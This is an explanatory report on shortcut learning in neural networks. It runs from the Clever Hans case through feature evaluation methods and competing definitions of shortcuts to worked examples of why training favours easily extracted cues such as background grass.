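# Shortcut learning and the evaluation of learned features

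## Features, training objectives and evaluations

Shortcut learning occurs when a learner gets the right answers by using a cue that its teachers did not intend and that will not always be present. Most of the research concerns neural networks, but the best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse that performed daily in a Berlin courtyard in the early 1900s. His owner, a former mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, charged no admission and let visitors approach the horse. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot, and von Osten rewarded correct answers with bread or carrots. Asked to add two fifths and one half, Hans tapped nine and then ten. He also gave the factors of 28, identified the wrong note in a chord and answered questions about calendar dates. He could answer strangers when von Osten was away, which made fraud seem unlikely, and in September 1904 a commission of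 thirteen men reported that it had found no tricks.

Pfungst (1911), in *Clever Hans* (first published in German in 1907), describes the tests that he and the psychologist Carl Stumpf ran on the horse Hans in the autumn of 1904. When Pfungst held up numerals that only Hans could see, Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials. When the questioner also knew the number, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know both. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right under these conditions, and 29 of 31 when the two men knew the total. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial, so tiredness or sulking could not explain the difference.

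Tests with large blinders showed that Hans relied on seeing the questioner. He answered only 2 of 35 questions correctly when he couldn't see the questioner, but 89% of 56 when he wore the blinders and could still see the questioner, which rules out discomfort as the cause of his errors. Pfungst then watched the questioners and found the signal. After asking a question, they leaned forward slightly to look at the hoof, and Hans started tapping. When the count reached the number they expected, their heads jerked up very slightly, and Hans stopped. Von Osten made these movements without knowing it. Once Pfungst could make them on purpose, he could also get Hans to give wrong answers. When he asked for three plus four and stayed bent over until the fourteenth tap, Hans answered fourteen.

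Hans had learned to read the questioner's head movements, which was a remarkable skill but not arithmetic. It earned him carrots as reliably as counting would have. In every ordinary exhibition, as in training, he could see a questioner who knew the answer, so his successes could not show whether he was counting or watching the questioner.

### The parts of a network

A neural network that labels photographs of cows receives each photograph as a grid of pixel values. The *encoder*, which is most of the network, turns those values into the *representation*, a list of commonly hundreds or thousands of numbers. The *readout*, often a single linear layer, turns the representation into a prediction. If *x* is the photograph and *f* is the encoder, the representation is *z = f(x)*. The readout computes one score per label as *Wz + b*, where *W* holds the weights and *b* holds a constant for each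 label. A standard formula then converts the scores into probabilities.

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network computes and can use, such as green ground, a patchy hide, or the outline of a head with horns. It usually corresponds to a weighted sum of many numbers in the network's representation of the input, rather than a single one. This sum is high when the property is present.

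The *training objective*, or loss, is the quantity that training minimises. For labelled photographs, this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, averaged over the training set. A cow photograph to which the network gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3. Training adjusts the weights of the encoder and readout together, in small steps, to lower this average. Because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct label, it is just as low whether the network bases that probability on the animal's shape or on the grass.

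*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) points out that cows stand on grass in most photographs, so detecting grass is a workable way to label them. Grass is a shortcut, a feature that works well in training and on similar test data but fails when its link with the intended answer breaks. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) illustrates this with a commercial labelling service. The service labelled cows on an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but not "cow". For another seaside picture, it returned "mammal" but not "cow". Three pictures can't show how often this happens, but the same paper also contains a proper measurement, described below.

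### Three ways of learning features

In the oldest approach, people label each photograph as cow, horse or tractor, and the network trains on the objective just described. Learning any feature that separates these classes lowers the loss, but learning one that separates none of them, such as whether the cow is lying down, does not.

Labels are expensive, so a second approach, self-supervised learning, trains the network on a task made from the photographs themselves, called a *pretext task*. For example, the network can learn to predict where in a photograph a patch came from, or to reconstruct the patches after about 70% of them are hidden. Contrastive methods, a large family, train the encoder to match two altered copies of one photograph and to tell them apart from other photographs. The answers to the pretext task aren't needed, so after training, researchers discard the part of the network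 that produced them and keep the encoder. They hope that a task such as filling in a cow's missing head required features that are useful for other tasks.

It is unsettled whether that hope is better founded than the hope placed in labels. *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (Marks, Knott and colleagues, 2024) describes self-supervised encoders as usually the better starting point for new tasks, because training on labels tends to produce features that help only with the original labels. But it also cites an earlier comparison of four self-supervised methods in which encoders trained on labels consistently did better after fine-tuning on other datasets.

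The third route uses photographs with their captions. Commonly, one encoder turns the photograph into a vector and another does the same for the caption. Training pulls the vectors of true pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known example. The captions determine which features are useful to encode. A caption such as "two cows on a beach" makes the beach worth encoding along with the cows, but captions that never name the breed don't train the encoder to record it. Such a model can also label a photograph without further training, by comparing it with text such as "a photo of a cow".

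### How researchers judge features

An encoder trained on a pretext task has no output for object classes such as "cow", so scoring its features requires a further step. The usual evaluations differ mainly in how much of the network they leave unchanged.

| Evaluation | Kept fixed | Trained for the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out data | Encoder and original readout | Nothing |
| Linear probe | Encoder | A new linear readout |
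| Nearest-neighbour classifier | Encoder | Nothing; stored labelled examples do the readout's work |
| Full fine-tuning | Nothing | Encoder and a new readout |
| Transfer | The encoder, or nothing | A new readout, or the whole network, on another dataset |

Held-out accuracy is the simplest evaluation. The researcher sets aside some labelled photographs before training and counts how many the trained network classifies correctly. The result is a single score for the encoder and readout together.

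A *linear probe* evaluates the encoder on its own. It is a logistic regression that takes the representation as its input, and researchers use it to test whether some weighted sum of those numbers separates cows from everything else. A *nearest-neighbour classifier* (k-NN) requires no such fitting. It stores the representations of labelled photographs, finds the *k* closest to the new one, and assigns the most common label among them. Closeness depends on the scale of each number in the representation, so a few large numbers can outweigh the rest, and researchers often normalise the representations first.

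Linear probes and k-NN can give different results for the same encoder. *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) includes results for DINO, a self-supervised method, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Two DINO encoders with different architectures scored almost the same with a linear probe, at 75.48% and 75.25%, but differed by about 3 percentage points with k-NN, at 72.62% and 69.53%.

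*Fine-tuning* attaches a new readout and trains the whole network, sometimes with only 10% or 1% of the labels. Engineers often do this in practice, but it is a flawed measure of the original features because a good final score may come from the pretrained representation or from the fine-tuning. *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders* (2026) freezes its text encoders for this reason. For example, an encoder that registers little besides grass may well learn the shape of a cow if it is fine-tuned on enough photographs of cows in barns. Anyone who used the final score to judge the pretraining would then wrongly conclude that the encoder had already learned that shape.

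There is also a reasonable case for evaluating features by fine-tuning instead of with a linear probe. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) reports the argument that brought fine-tuning back into favour, which is that linear-probe scores did not track scores after fine-tuning or transfer, and that a linear probe misses features that are strong but not arranged linearly. According to *Know Your Self-supervised Learning* (2023), a survey, most papers on methods that compare or discriminate between images report linear probes, while most papers on methods that reconstruct images report fine-tuning. This makes the headline results of the two kinds of method hard to compare.

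*Transfer* means using the encoder on a task it was not trained for. For example, the cow encoder might be used to tell bird species apart or find cattle in aerial photographs. Transfer comes closest to testing general usefulness directly, but nobody can run every possible task, so researchers use quicker evaluations to predict it. Marks and colleagues tested these predictions for 26 self-supervised models, all trained on ImageNet. They ranked the models by each evaluation on ImageNet and again on other image collections, then correlated the rankings, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 no relation. The ImageNet linear probe was the best predictor on average, at 0.85, followed by k-NN at 0.84. When the models were fine-tuned on the new data, however, fine-tuning on ImageNet with few labels predicted the results better than either.

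Those later tasks were all image classification. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) attached 70 image encoders to each of three language models, trained all 210 combinations with the same recipe, and scored them on eleven benchmarks that included answering questions about pictures and reading text in them. Linear-probe scores correlated with the results at only 0.48 to 0.59, and k-NN scores at 0.53 to 0.60. Noise in the benchmark results doesn't fully explain these low correlations, because the team's own measure, which checks whether images that lie close together have captions that also lie close together, reached 0.82 to 0.90. The encoders in this study were much more varied than the 26 ImageNet models, so the drop from 0.85 can't all be attributed to the change of task. Still, a probe that ranks encoders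 well for image classification is only a moderate predictor of which one will work well in a language model.

### Same-distribution and shifted tests

Each of these evaluations also depends on where its test photographs come from. A *same-distribution test* draws them the same way as the training photographs, typically by splitting one collection at random. If 95% of the training cows stand on grass, so do about 95% of the test cows. A *shifted test* uses photographs that differ systematically from the training set, such as photographs of cows on beaches.

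Beery and colleagues built both kinds of test from photographs taken by automatic wildlife cameras. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes. The researchers took twenty locations in the American Southwest and trained a classifier on images from ten of them, taken on even-numbered days. They tested it on images from odd-numbered days at the same ten locations, and then on images from nine new locations in the same region with the same kinds of animal. They alternated days because separating the training and test images by a single cut-off date would have introduced a small seasonal shift. The classifier mislabelled 19.06% of the animals at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones.

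Cropping each picture to the animal, which removes most of the scenery, reduced the error rates to 8.14% at familiar locations and 19.56% at new ones, but the rate at new locations was still more than double. A crop keeps the lighting, the camera angle and any background around the animal's legs, so the experiment shows the size of the failure more clearly than its cause. The mix of species was similar in the two sets, and Beery and colleagues doubt that it explains the gap. *WildIng* (2026) pairs the same photographs with pictures from the African savanna to study what happens when a model moves between regions.

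A transfer score does not necessarily measure performance under distribution shift, even though it uses a new dataset. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual procedure, which is to train the encoder on ImageNet, train a linear probe on the training images of a second dataset, and test it on held-out images from that second dataset. The second dataset is new to the encoder, but the probe is trained and tested on the same kind of image, so it can pick up a shortcut of its own that still works on the test images.

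*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports an experiment that trained probes to classify digits from ten fixed representations, ranging from raw pixels to large pretrained encoders. In the training images, each digit had its own texture. The probes averaged 98.7% accuracy on new images with the same pairing. When texture and digit conflicted, they averaged 0.5% and predicted the digit associated with the texture 97.5% of the time. Accuracy on the conflicting images fell as texture predicted the label more reliably in the probe's training data. The encoders were the same throughout, so the failure came from what the probe had learned to use.

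High probe scores can also mislead because a linear probe can succeed on an untrained network. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) tested small networks on inputs computed from two hidden numbers. A linear probe recovered those numbers almost perfectly from a network with random weights, provided it had about a hundred features. With enough random mixtures of the input, some weighted sum of them will approximate nearly any smooth quantity. The random network differed from a trained one only in how well the numbers predicted the features. They accounted for about 20% of the variation in the random network's features, against 99% in a network trained to report them with a penalty on large weights. These inputs were much simpler than photographs, and in the same paper real pretrained encoders did show more structure than random ones,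 but a probe's success alone would not have revealed that structure.

Suppose the cow network scores 95% on held-out photographs, and a linear probe on its encoder does equally well. The encoder may or may not represent the shape of a cow. If it does, the readout may use either that shape or the grass. And a shape feature that is good enough for these photographs might not help a farmer count cattle from a drone. What does a high score on either test establish about the features?

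## What a shortcut is, and when a test cannot detect it

A high score on a same-distribution test rules out many explanations of how a network reaches its answers, but it usually leaves several. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which a network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller. Most people would sort the pictures by shape, but sorting by location or by the number of white pixels would work just as well.

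The network had three fully connected layers, so every unit received input from every unit in the previous layer. It easily classified new pictures with the stars and moons in the same positions as in training. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, the network did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to classify by location and nothing in the training pictures showed that this was the wrong cue.

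### Four classes of decision rule

A decision rule assigns a label to every possible picture. Geirhos and colleagues sort these rules into four nested classes. The first holds every rule, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever a picture contains a white pixel. The second holds those that label the training pictures correctly. The third holds those that also succeed on new pictures from the same distribution, which excludes rules that overfit. The fourth holds the intended solution, which also works when the pictures change in ways that should not matter. Shortcuts are the rules that pass the same-distribution test but fall outside the fourth class.

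| Rule for stars and moons | Training pictures | New pictures, same layout | Location randomised | Size randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" if any pixel is white | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Memorise each training picture | Works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Use location | Works | Works | Fails | Works |
| Count white pixels | Works | Works | Works | Fails |
| Use shape | Works | Works | Works | Works |

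A test with randomised locations detects a network that relies on location, but a network that counts pixels would still pass. Passing a shifted test therefore shows only that the network does not depend on the correlations that the test breaks.

Whether a set of pictures offers a shortcut also depends on the design of the network. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network would have been unable to use location at all, because it applies the same small filters at every position in the picture.

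### Competing definitions

Under this definition, whether a rule is a shortcut depends on how it scores on two kinds of test. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, define shortcuts by the task instead. Whoever sets the task decides which input features are relevant to it. Any correlation between the answer and another feature is spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. In their running example, a network should sort birds into landbirds and waterbirds by the characteristics of the bird. If it relies on the water in the background, it takes a shortcut, even if nobody ever tests it on a duck in a field.

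They also separate two origins of such correlations. Waterbirds spend more time on water, so that correlation comes from the world. If a photographer's signature appeared only on the waterbird pictures, that correlation would come from the data collection. More careful collection would remove the signatures, but a faithful sample of the world would still show most waterbirds on water.

*Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues, 2024) defines a shortcut relative to an evaluation task, as an easily learned feature that minimises the training objective but may not be enough for the evaluation. In its example, a photograph has two captions, one mentioning a couple of boats and a red car, the other a couple of boats and a car on a street. A model can often match the photograph to either caption from the boats and the car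 alone, so training does little to make it encode the colour or the street. Unlike the location of a star, which has nothing to do with being a star, the boats are relevant. Relying on them still counts as a shortcut because they are only part of what the captions describe.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, observe that the field still lacks a unified formal definition of a shortcut, and propose one that compares two features. Suppose a model sorts photographs into cows and horses, and the features are the ground and the animal's shape. To calculate *S* for one feature, take all pairs of photographs that differ in that feature but match in the other. Score each pair 1 if the model gives both photographs the same label and 0 if not, then subtract 1 if their true labels are the same. *S* is the average score. A model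 that goes entirely by the ground gives different labels to photographs of the same animal on different ground, so its *S*(ground) is −1. It gives the same label to different animals on the same ground, so its *S*(shape) is +1. Ground is a shortcut relative to shape if *S*(ground) is lower than *S*(shape). Half the difference measures the bias, which is 1 for this model and 0 for a model that goes entirely by shape.

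The definition is precise but very broad. Li and colleagues assume that a "core" feature always matches the true label, and prove that any model with imperfect accuracy then has some shortcut relative to it. They define a feature as any property with as many values as there are labels, which includes the model's own output. A model that merely misclassifies a few blurred photographs could therefore count as taking a shortcut.

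An advantage of Geirhos and colleagues' definition for judging an encoder is that researchers can apply it by running tests. But to decide which shifted tests are fair, they also need something like the list of relevant features in Steinmann and colleagues' definition. For example, a network has not taken a shortcut just because it fails to label cows in photographs of pure static.

### Overfitting, leakage, confounding and spurious correlation

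The usual check for overfitting is to look for a gap between the training score and the score on new data of the same kind. A shortcut doesn't cause such a gap, so this check can't detect it.

Data leakage occurs when a model is trained on information that will not be available when it makes real predictions. For example, a table for predicting yearly salaries might include a column of monthly salaries. Leakage also occurs when X-rays of the same patient are in both the training and test sets, because a network can then score well by recognising the patient. Keeping all of a patient's X-rays in the same set prevents this. But if all the cows in a dataset are standing on grass, grass will predict cows in both the training and test sets, however the images are split.

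A confounder is a common cause of two things that makes them correlate. In the bird example, Steinmann and colleagues treat the bird's characteristics as the confounder because they determine both where the bird lives and which class it belongs to. Many machine-learning papers use the word for the shortcut feature itself, which Steinmann and colleagues advise against. Shortcuts can also arise without a common cause. Umbrellas predict rain because people open them when it rains, but a model that relied on umbrellas would fail if a shop handed them out on a sunny day.

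In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that isn't causal, whether it comes from chance or from a common cause. Machine-learning researchers seldom use the term that way. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers and found that only 12 relied on a causal definition. The others called a correlation spurious for one or more of these reasons:

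| Why the correlation counts as spurious | Papers | Share of the 287 |
|---|---|---|
| It does not generalise to unseen data | 126 | 44% |
| It is not relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| Using it does social or ethical harm | 80 | 28% |
| A human would not use it | 53 | 18% |

All of these reasons can apply to one case. Bell and Wang discuss a network that was meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals. It had learned to spot a metal token that technicians place on the patient, which appears in the corner of the image in a slightly different position at each hospital. The token is irrelevant to the disease, fails as a cue elsewhere, and would not interest a doctor, and relying on it could lead to a harmful misdiagnosis. In other cases only some of the reasons apply, and a correlation that is spurious to one researcher may be acceptable to another. Eisenstein (2022),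 in *Informativeness and Invariance*, likewise finds that researchers often use the term without a formal definition, and discusses a proposal to call every simple correlation between a single word and a label spurious.

Steinmann and colleagues' usage is the clearest for this report. They use "spurious correlation" for a property of the data and "shortcut" for a model's reliance on that correlation. For example, cows and grass may be correlated in a collection of photographs, but a network trained on it need not use the grass to recognize cows.

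### Why a shared test cannot tell the rules apart

A *shared-objective evaluation* is one that uses the same data distribution, labels or loss as training. The case against reading much into such an evaluation has two premises and a conclusion:

1. In the training distribution, the shortcut predicts the answer about as well as the intended feature does, or better.
2. The evaluation uses that distribution, those labels or that loss, so the shortcut earns as much credit there as it did in training.
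3. A good score therefore cannot show whether the network learned the intended feature.

Suppose the training and test pictures come from the same distribution. Two rules that give the same answer on every picture that can occur will get the same score on any test set, however large. If they disagree on a small fraction of pictures, their expected accuracies can differ by at most that fraction. A larger test set makes each score more precise but does not increase the difference in expected accuracy.

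A test score can show that a network relies on more than a suspected shortcut if the score is higher than the shortcut could achieve on its own. If grass predicted cows only 70% of the time, for example, a network with 95% accuracy would have to be using something besides grass. This only works for shortcuts that somebody has thought of and measured.

A high score leaves open whether a network has taken a shortcut. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) provides evidence that models with the same score can learn different rules. It compares models that differ only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets their initial weights, and that do equally well on same-distribution tests. Their performance varied on stress tests, which probe practically important behaviour. If the stress tests had simply been harder, all the models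 should have lost about the same amount.

### What training and evaluation can share

When training and test data come from the same distribution, the test score doesn't measure how well a model performs if a property stops correlating with the label. That property may be the scenery, the make of camera or the JPEG compression of the files, and nobody may have noticed it.

A test that uses the same labels as training cannot show whether a network has failed to learn something that none of those labels depends on. Bell and Wang describe an ImageNet photograph of a person proudly holding up a fish. Its label is "tench", the species of the fish, and the 1,000 ImageNet classes include "scuba diver" but not "angler" or "person". A new set of photographs with the same labels could reveal whether the network depends on the original backgrounds, but not whether the encoder can tell that the person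 is proud of the catch, since no label depends on that.

A test that uses the same objective as training can fail to show what a model hasn't learned, even on new data. Bleeker and colleagues study image-caption retrieval, in which a model must find the caption that belongs to a photograph, or the photograph that belongs to a caption, by comparing their representations. Contrastive training optimises the same comparison. To see what this objective rewards, they overlaid a number in handwritten digits on each photograph and added the same number to the end of its captions. When every photograph had its own number, a model could match the pairs by reading the digits alone. The pictures and captions were otherwise intact, so a model that had learned everything useful in them should have lost nothing.

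They fine-tuned CLIP in this way, trained a smaller model from scratch, and tested both with and without the numbers. Both models came to rely mainly on the numbers and captured less of the real content. Relying on the numbers would have raised their scores on a retrieval test that kept them. The numbers were artificial and unusually easy to use, so the experiment shows that a model trained with a contrastive loss can learn to rely on a shortcut, but not how often ordinary photographs contain comparable cues.

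Built-in invariances are properties that the training procedure or the architecture leads the network to ignore. A contrastive method that matches differently coloured copies of a photograph encourages the encoder to discard colour. If the test only requires telling cows from horses, discarding colour does no harm and may even help. The loss becomes visible when someone wants to tell a red cow from a black one. Geirhos and colleagues point out that some invariance is desirable, since a cow remains a cow when it moves to the left of the picture, but that networks can also become invariant to almost everything a person would use to recognise an object.

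The same benchmark may also be used both to choose a model and to evaluate it. Suppose a team trains fifty encoders and keeps the one with the best score on a public test. None of the encoders trained on the test photographs, but the team used those photographs to choose among them. If a shortcut raises the score, the choice favours encoders that exploit it, and the winner's score on the same benchmark does not reveal this effect. Testing on a fresh sample from the same source would correct for lucky scores, but the shortcut would still raise the score.

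### Three encoders and one misleading score

A calculation shows how far the score and the quality of the features can diverge. Suppose the task is to say whether a photograph contains a cow, and half of the photographs do. The shortcut is green ground, which agrees with the label 95% of the time. The intended feature is a shape detector that sometimes misses half-hidden animals and agrees with the label 90% of the time. Each feature is as reliable on photographs with cows as on those without, and their errors are independent given the label. Encoder A keeps only the shortcut, B keeps only the intended feature, and C keeps both.

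With the best possible readout, A scores 95% and B scores 90%. C has more information than either, but it also scores 95%. The two features disagree on 14% of the photographs, and in those cases the shortcut is right 68% of the time, because odds of 95 to 5 are stronger evidence than odds of 90 to 10. The best readout therefore uses the shortcut's answer whenever the features disagree, so C gives the same answer as A for every photograph.

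A and C differ in loss in a way that accuracy does not show. C's readout can give almost all the probability to one answer when the two features agree, and suitably less when they disagree. Its average loss is about 0.12, compared with 0.20 for A and 0.33 for B. The shortcut therefore lowers the loss even for an encoder that already has the intended feature. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) bases its definition of a spurious feature on this property. In training, such a feature adds information about the answer beyond what the core feature provides, but in deployment it adds none.

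If the researcher then randomizes the ground, so that it agrees with the label only half the time, the results depend on whether the researcher keeps the original readouts or fits new ones to the new photographs.

| Test | A: shortcut only | B: intended only | C: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared test | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Shortcut random in one ninth of cases, original readouts | 90% | 90% | 90% |
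| Shortcut always random, original readouts | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Shortcut always random, new readouts | 50% | 90% | 90% |

With the original readouts, C does as badly as A, even though C's encoder contains the shape of the animal. Refitting the readout lets C use the shape and raises its accuracy to 90%, but it cannot help A, whose encoder contains only the shortcut. The score with the refitted readout shows what the encoder contains, and the score with the original readout shows what the network was using. The shared test ranks C level with A and puts B last, so a team that picked an encoder by its accuracy on that test would reject B and have no reason to prefer C to A.

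If the shortcut is random in a fraction *q* of the test cases, A's accuracy is 0.95(1 − *q*) + 0.5*q*, or 0.95 − 0.45*q*. This equals B's 0.90 when *q* is one ninth, which is the tie shown in the table. A is more accurate on average if the ground is uninformative in fewer than one in nine of the photographs the network will be given, and B is more accurate if the fraction is higher. The example assumes that using the intended feature lowers accuracy on the shared test by five points. It may not always do so. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* suggests that steering a model towards more credible behaviour can leave its same-distribution score unharmed.

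A researcher could also detect A's shortcut on the shared test by breaking down the results. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a common measure that groups the test cases by label and spurious attribute, then reports the error in the worst group. Here the groups would include cows on grass and cows off it. A gets every cow off grass wrong, while B gets 90% of them right. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) also describes models that are accurate on average but no better than guessing where the correlation is absent or reversed.

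This breakdown requires someone to have suspected that the ground was a shortcut and labelled it. It also requires images in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. A thousand photographs from the example would include about fifty such images, but the test with stars and moons has none, so no regrouping of it could distinguish reliance on location from reliance on shape.

### Does "intended" depend on who is asking?

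Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution depends on who is judging. Steinmann and colleagues give an example in which the task changes to classifying birds by their habitat, so the water becomes the relevant feature and the bird's own characteristics become the source of spurious correlations. Human judgement does not settle the matter either. Bell and Wang note that visual perception experiments on Western samples often give different results when repeated in other societies, and that in medicine the aim may be to do better than people.

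This objection refutes any claim that a feature is a shortcut regardless of the task, but it weakens the argument about evaluation much less. In the example above, A falls from 95% to 50% when the ground becomes random, whether or not anyone disapproves of using the ground. The observer chooses which changes matter. Once a farmer says that the cattle will be standing in barns, anyone can measure how well each encoder works there.

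Bell and Wang argue that no rule can generalise to every possible distribution, because any correlation will fail in some of them. They found that researchers rarely specify where a correlation should hold, and that even a phrase such as "natural shift" could mean photographs from another city or from another continent. Anyone who claims that an encoder has learned "non-robust" features therefore needs to say which changes the features should withstand, or the claim cannot be tested.

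### Is a stable correlation legitimate evidence?

Cows usually stand on grass, and it seems unreasonable to forbid a network from using that fact. In a cleaner example from Bell and Wang, the height of the tides correlates with the brightness of the night because the moon affects both. The correlation is spurious in the statistician's sense, but it is a stable fact about nature, and a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do reasonably well. People use context too. According to Geirhos and colleagues, people recognise objects faster in familiar settings, but they are affected much less than networks when the setting is missing. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a benchmark for spurious correlations, accepts that such features are not always harmful. It treats a feature as harmful when it is enough on its own to trigger the label, as when a network labels an empty field "cow".

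Ignoring an unreliable cue can be dangerous. In *Contextual Reliability*, Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues (2023) consider a self-driving car that can see how fast the car in the next lane is going. The self-driving car should not copy the other car if it runs a red light. But if the other car slows down at a crossing, there may be a pedestrian whom the self-driving car can't see. A system designed to ignore neighbouring cars would miss that warning. Ghosal and colleagues propose first identifying which features matter in each context, then training the model to rely only on those.

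The objection is therefore right about many individual cases. A is more accurate than B for a user whose photographs break the correlation rarely enough to fall below the one-ninth threshold. But average accuracy isn't the only consideration, because A makes all its mistakes on the exceptions, and the exceptions may be people. Bell and Wang discuss systems that detect abusive posts online. Many minority groups receive a lot of abuse, so mentions of them are a stable, true predictor of it. A system that uses this predictor will also flag innocent posts in which members of those groups mention their identity.

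A stable correlation does not make the shared test more informative either. Even if grass remains excellent evidence of cows for the next ten years, A and C still score the same, and the farmer cannot tell from their accuracy which of them could learn to find a cow in a barn.

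## Why training favours the easier feature

In the example of the three encoders, green ground indicated the label more reliably than the animal's shape did, so even an ideal learner would have relied on it. But networks also rely on shortcuts that are no more reliable than the intended feature, and sometimes less. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains this by separating two properties of a feature. *Predictivity* is how reliably the feature indicates the training label, and *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input. A pasture's colour is easier to extract than a cow's outline, because the pasture fills much of the photograph and averaging the pixels is enough to detect its colour. To detect the outline, a network has to combine many edges, wherever the cow is in the image.

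### When availability outweighs predictivity

Hermann and colleagues generated data in which they could set the two properties separately. Each example has a label, +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, one for the shortcut and one for the intended feature. Each number is drawn from a bell curve centred above zero when the label is +1 and below zero when it is −1. The predictivity of a feature is the probability that its number has the same sign as the label. A predictivity of 90% requires a centre about 1.28 standard deviations from zero.

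To control availability, the researchers multiplied each hidden number by an amplification factor and placed the result along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space. The network's input was the sum of the two resulting vectors. A large factor makes a feature more available, like a colour that covers many pixels. In other runs, they made a feature harder to recover by first passing it through layers of a random network, a method they call nesting.

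After training, they tested each network on a grid of 900 combinations of the two numbers and measured how closely its answers followed each feature. The best possible classifier would also give the shortcut some weight, so they subtracted that classifier's reliance on the shortcut from the network's and called any excess *shortcut bias*.

The intended feature had a predictivity of 90% throughout. When the shortcut was equally predictive, the networks relied more on whichever feature was more amplified. With enough amplification, they relied mainly on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. For example, a shortcut with a predictivity of 85% produced a clear bias when it was amplified 64 times as much as the intended feature, and this bias grew with the number of layers. Linear models showed little bias, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias towards the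 shortcut.

A factor of 64 is extreme, but a much smaller one was enough in pictures. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, to predict the label. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network relied too much on the circle's colour, even when it was less predictive than the square's. They also used Waterbirds, a collection of bird pictures in which the background correlates with the type of bird. The bird itself was 99% predictive, yet as the background became more predictive in training, accuracy on pictures with the wrong background fell much faster than an optimal classifier's would have. Removing the background's colour or blanking out parts of the background improved accuracy on those pictures.

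### Features before and after training

Some features are easier to read than others even in a network with random weights. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made pictures of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours. They trained linear probes to read these features from two kinds of image network, before and after the networks were trained. In the untrained networks, colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture. Training a network to report one of the three made that feature easier to read, unless it was already perfectly readable. The other two became harder to read than before training, though the probes still identified them better than chance.

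Two features were then made to predict the label perfectly. The trained networks represented colour much better than shape, and shape much better than texture, the same order as before training. In some layers, the less well represented feature was harder to decode than in the untrained network, even though it predicted the label perfectly. This is an example of feature suppression, which contrastive training without labels can also produce.

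Hermann and Lampinen also tested a shortcut that was less reliable than the intended feature. The inputs were strings of 32 ones and zeros. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature from the first half. The hard feature, in the second half, was an exclusive-or (XOR), which depends on whether two values differ. No linear layer can compute it. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. When the easy feature was uninformative, the network used the hard one, so the 256 training examples were enough to learn it. When the easy feature agreed with the label 80% of the time, the network relied on it instead. Probes could then recover little of the hard feature, and nonlinear probes did not do much better.

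In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues trained networks on pictures of simple shapes whose colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly, so reliability could not explain which cue a network learned. They used a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small vision transformer, training each ten times from different random weights. To see which cue a network had learned, they tested it on pictures that combined the cues in new ways. All three relied overwhelmingly on colour. When colour was not available as a cue, they relied mainly on size. With photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, although none of the labelled cues fully explained the networks' training accuracy.

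Scimeca and colleagues measured how simple each cue was by finding the smallest version of the convolutional network that could learn it with under 1% training error. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. This matches the order in which the convolutional network used the cues. They also restarted training at increasing distances from solutions that used each cue. Training often returned to the colour solution even from far away, but it switched from the other cues to colour as the distance grew. By this second measure, shape ranked ahead of size, but colour was still first and orientation last.

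### The first step of a linear model

A small calculation shows how training comes to favour an available feature. The model is linear, with two inputs and output *w₁x₁ + w₂x₂*, and both weights start at zero. The label *y* is +1 or −1, each equally often. Each input is a feature *u*, also +1 or −1, multiplied by a scale *a*. The correlation *r* between a feature and the label is twice their rate of agreement minus one.

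1. With zero weights, the output is 0 for every example. The gradient for each weight is then proportional to the average of *y* times *x*, which is *ar*.
2. If the loss is half the squared error, one step with learning rate *η* sets the weight to *ηar*. The logistic loss, which is the usual choice for classification, gives half that value for both weights.
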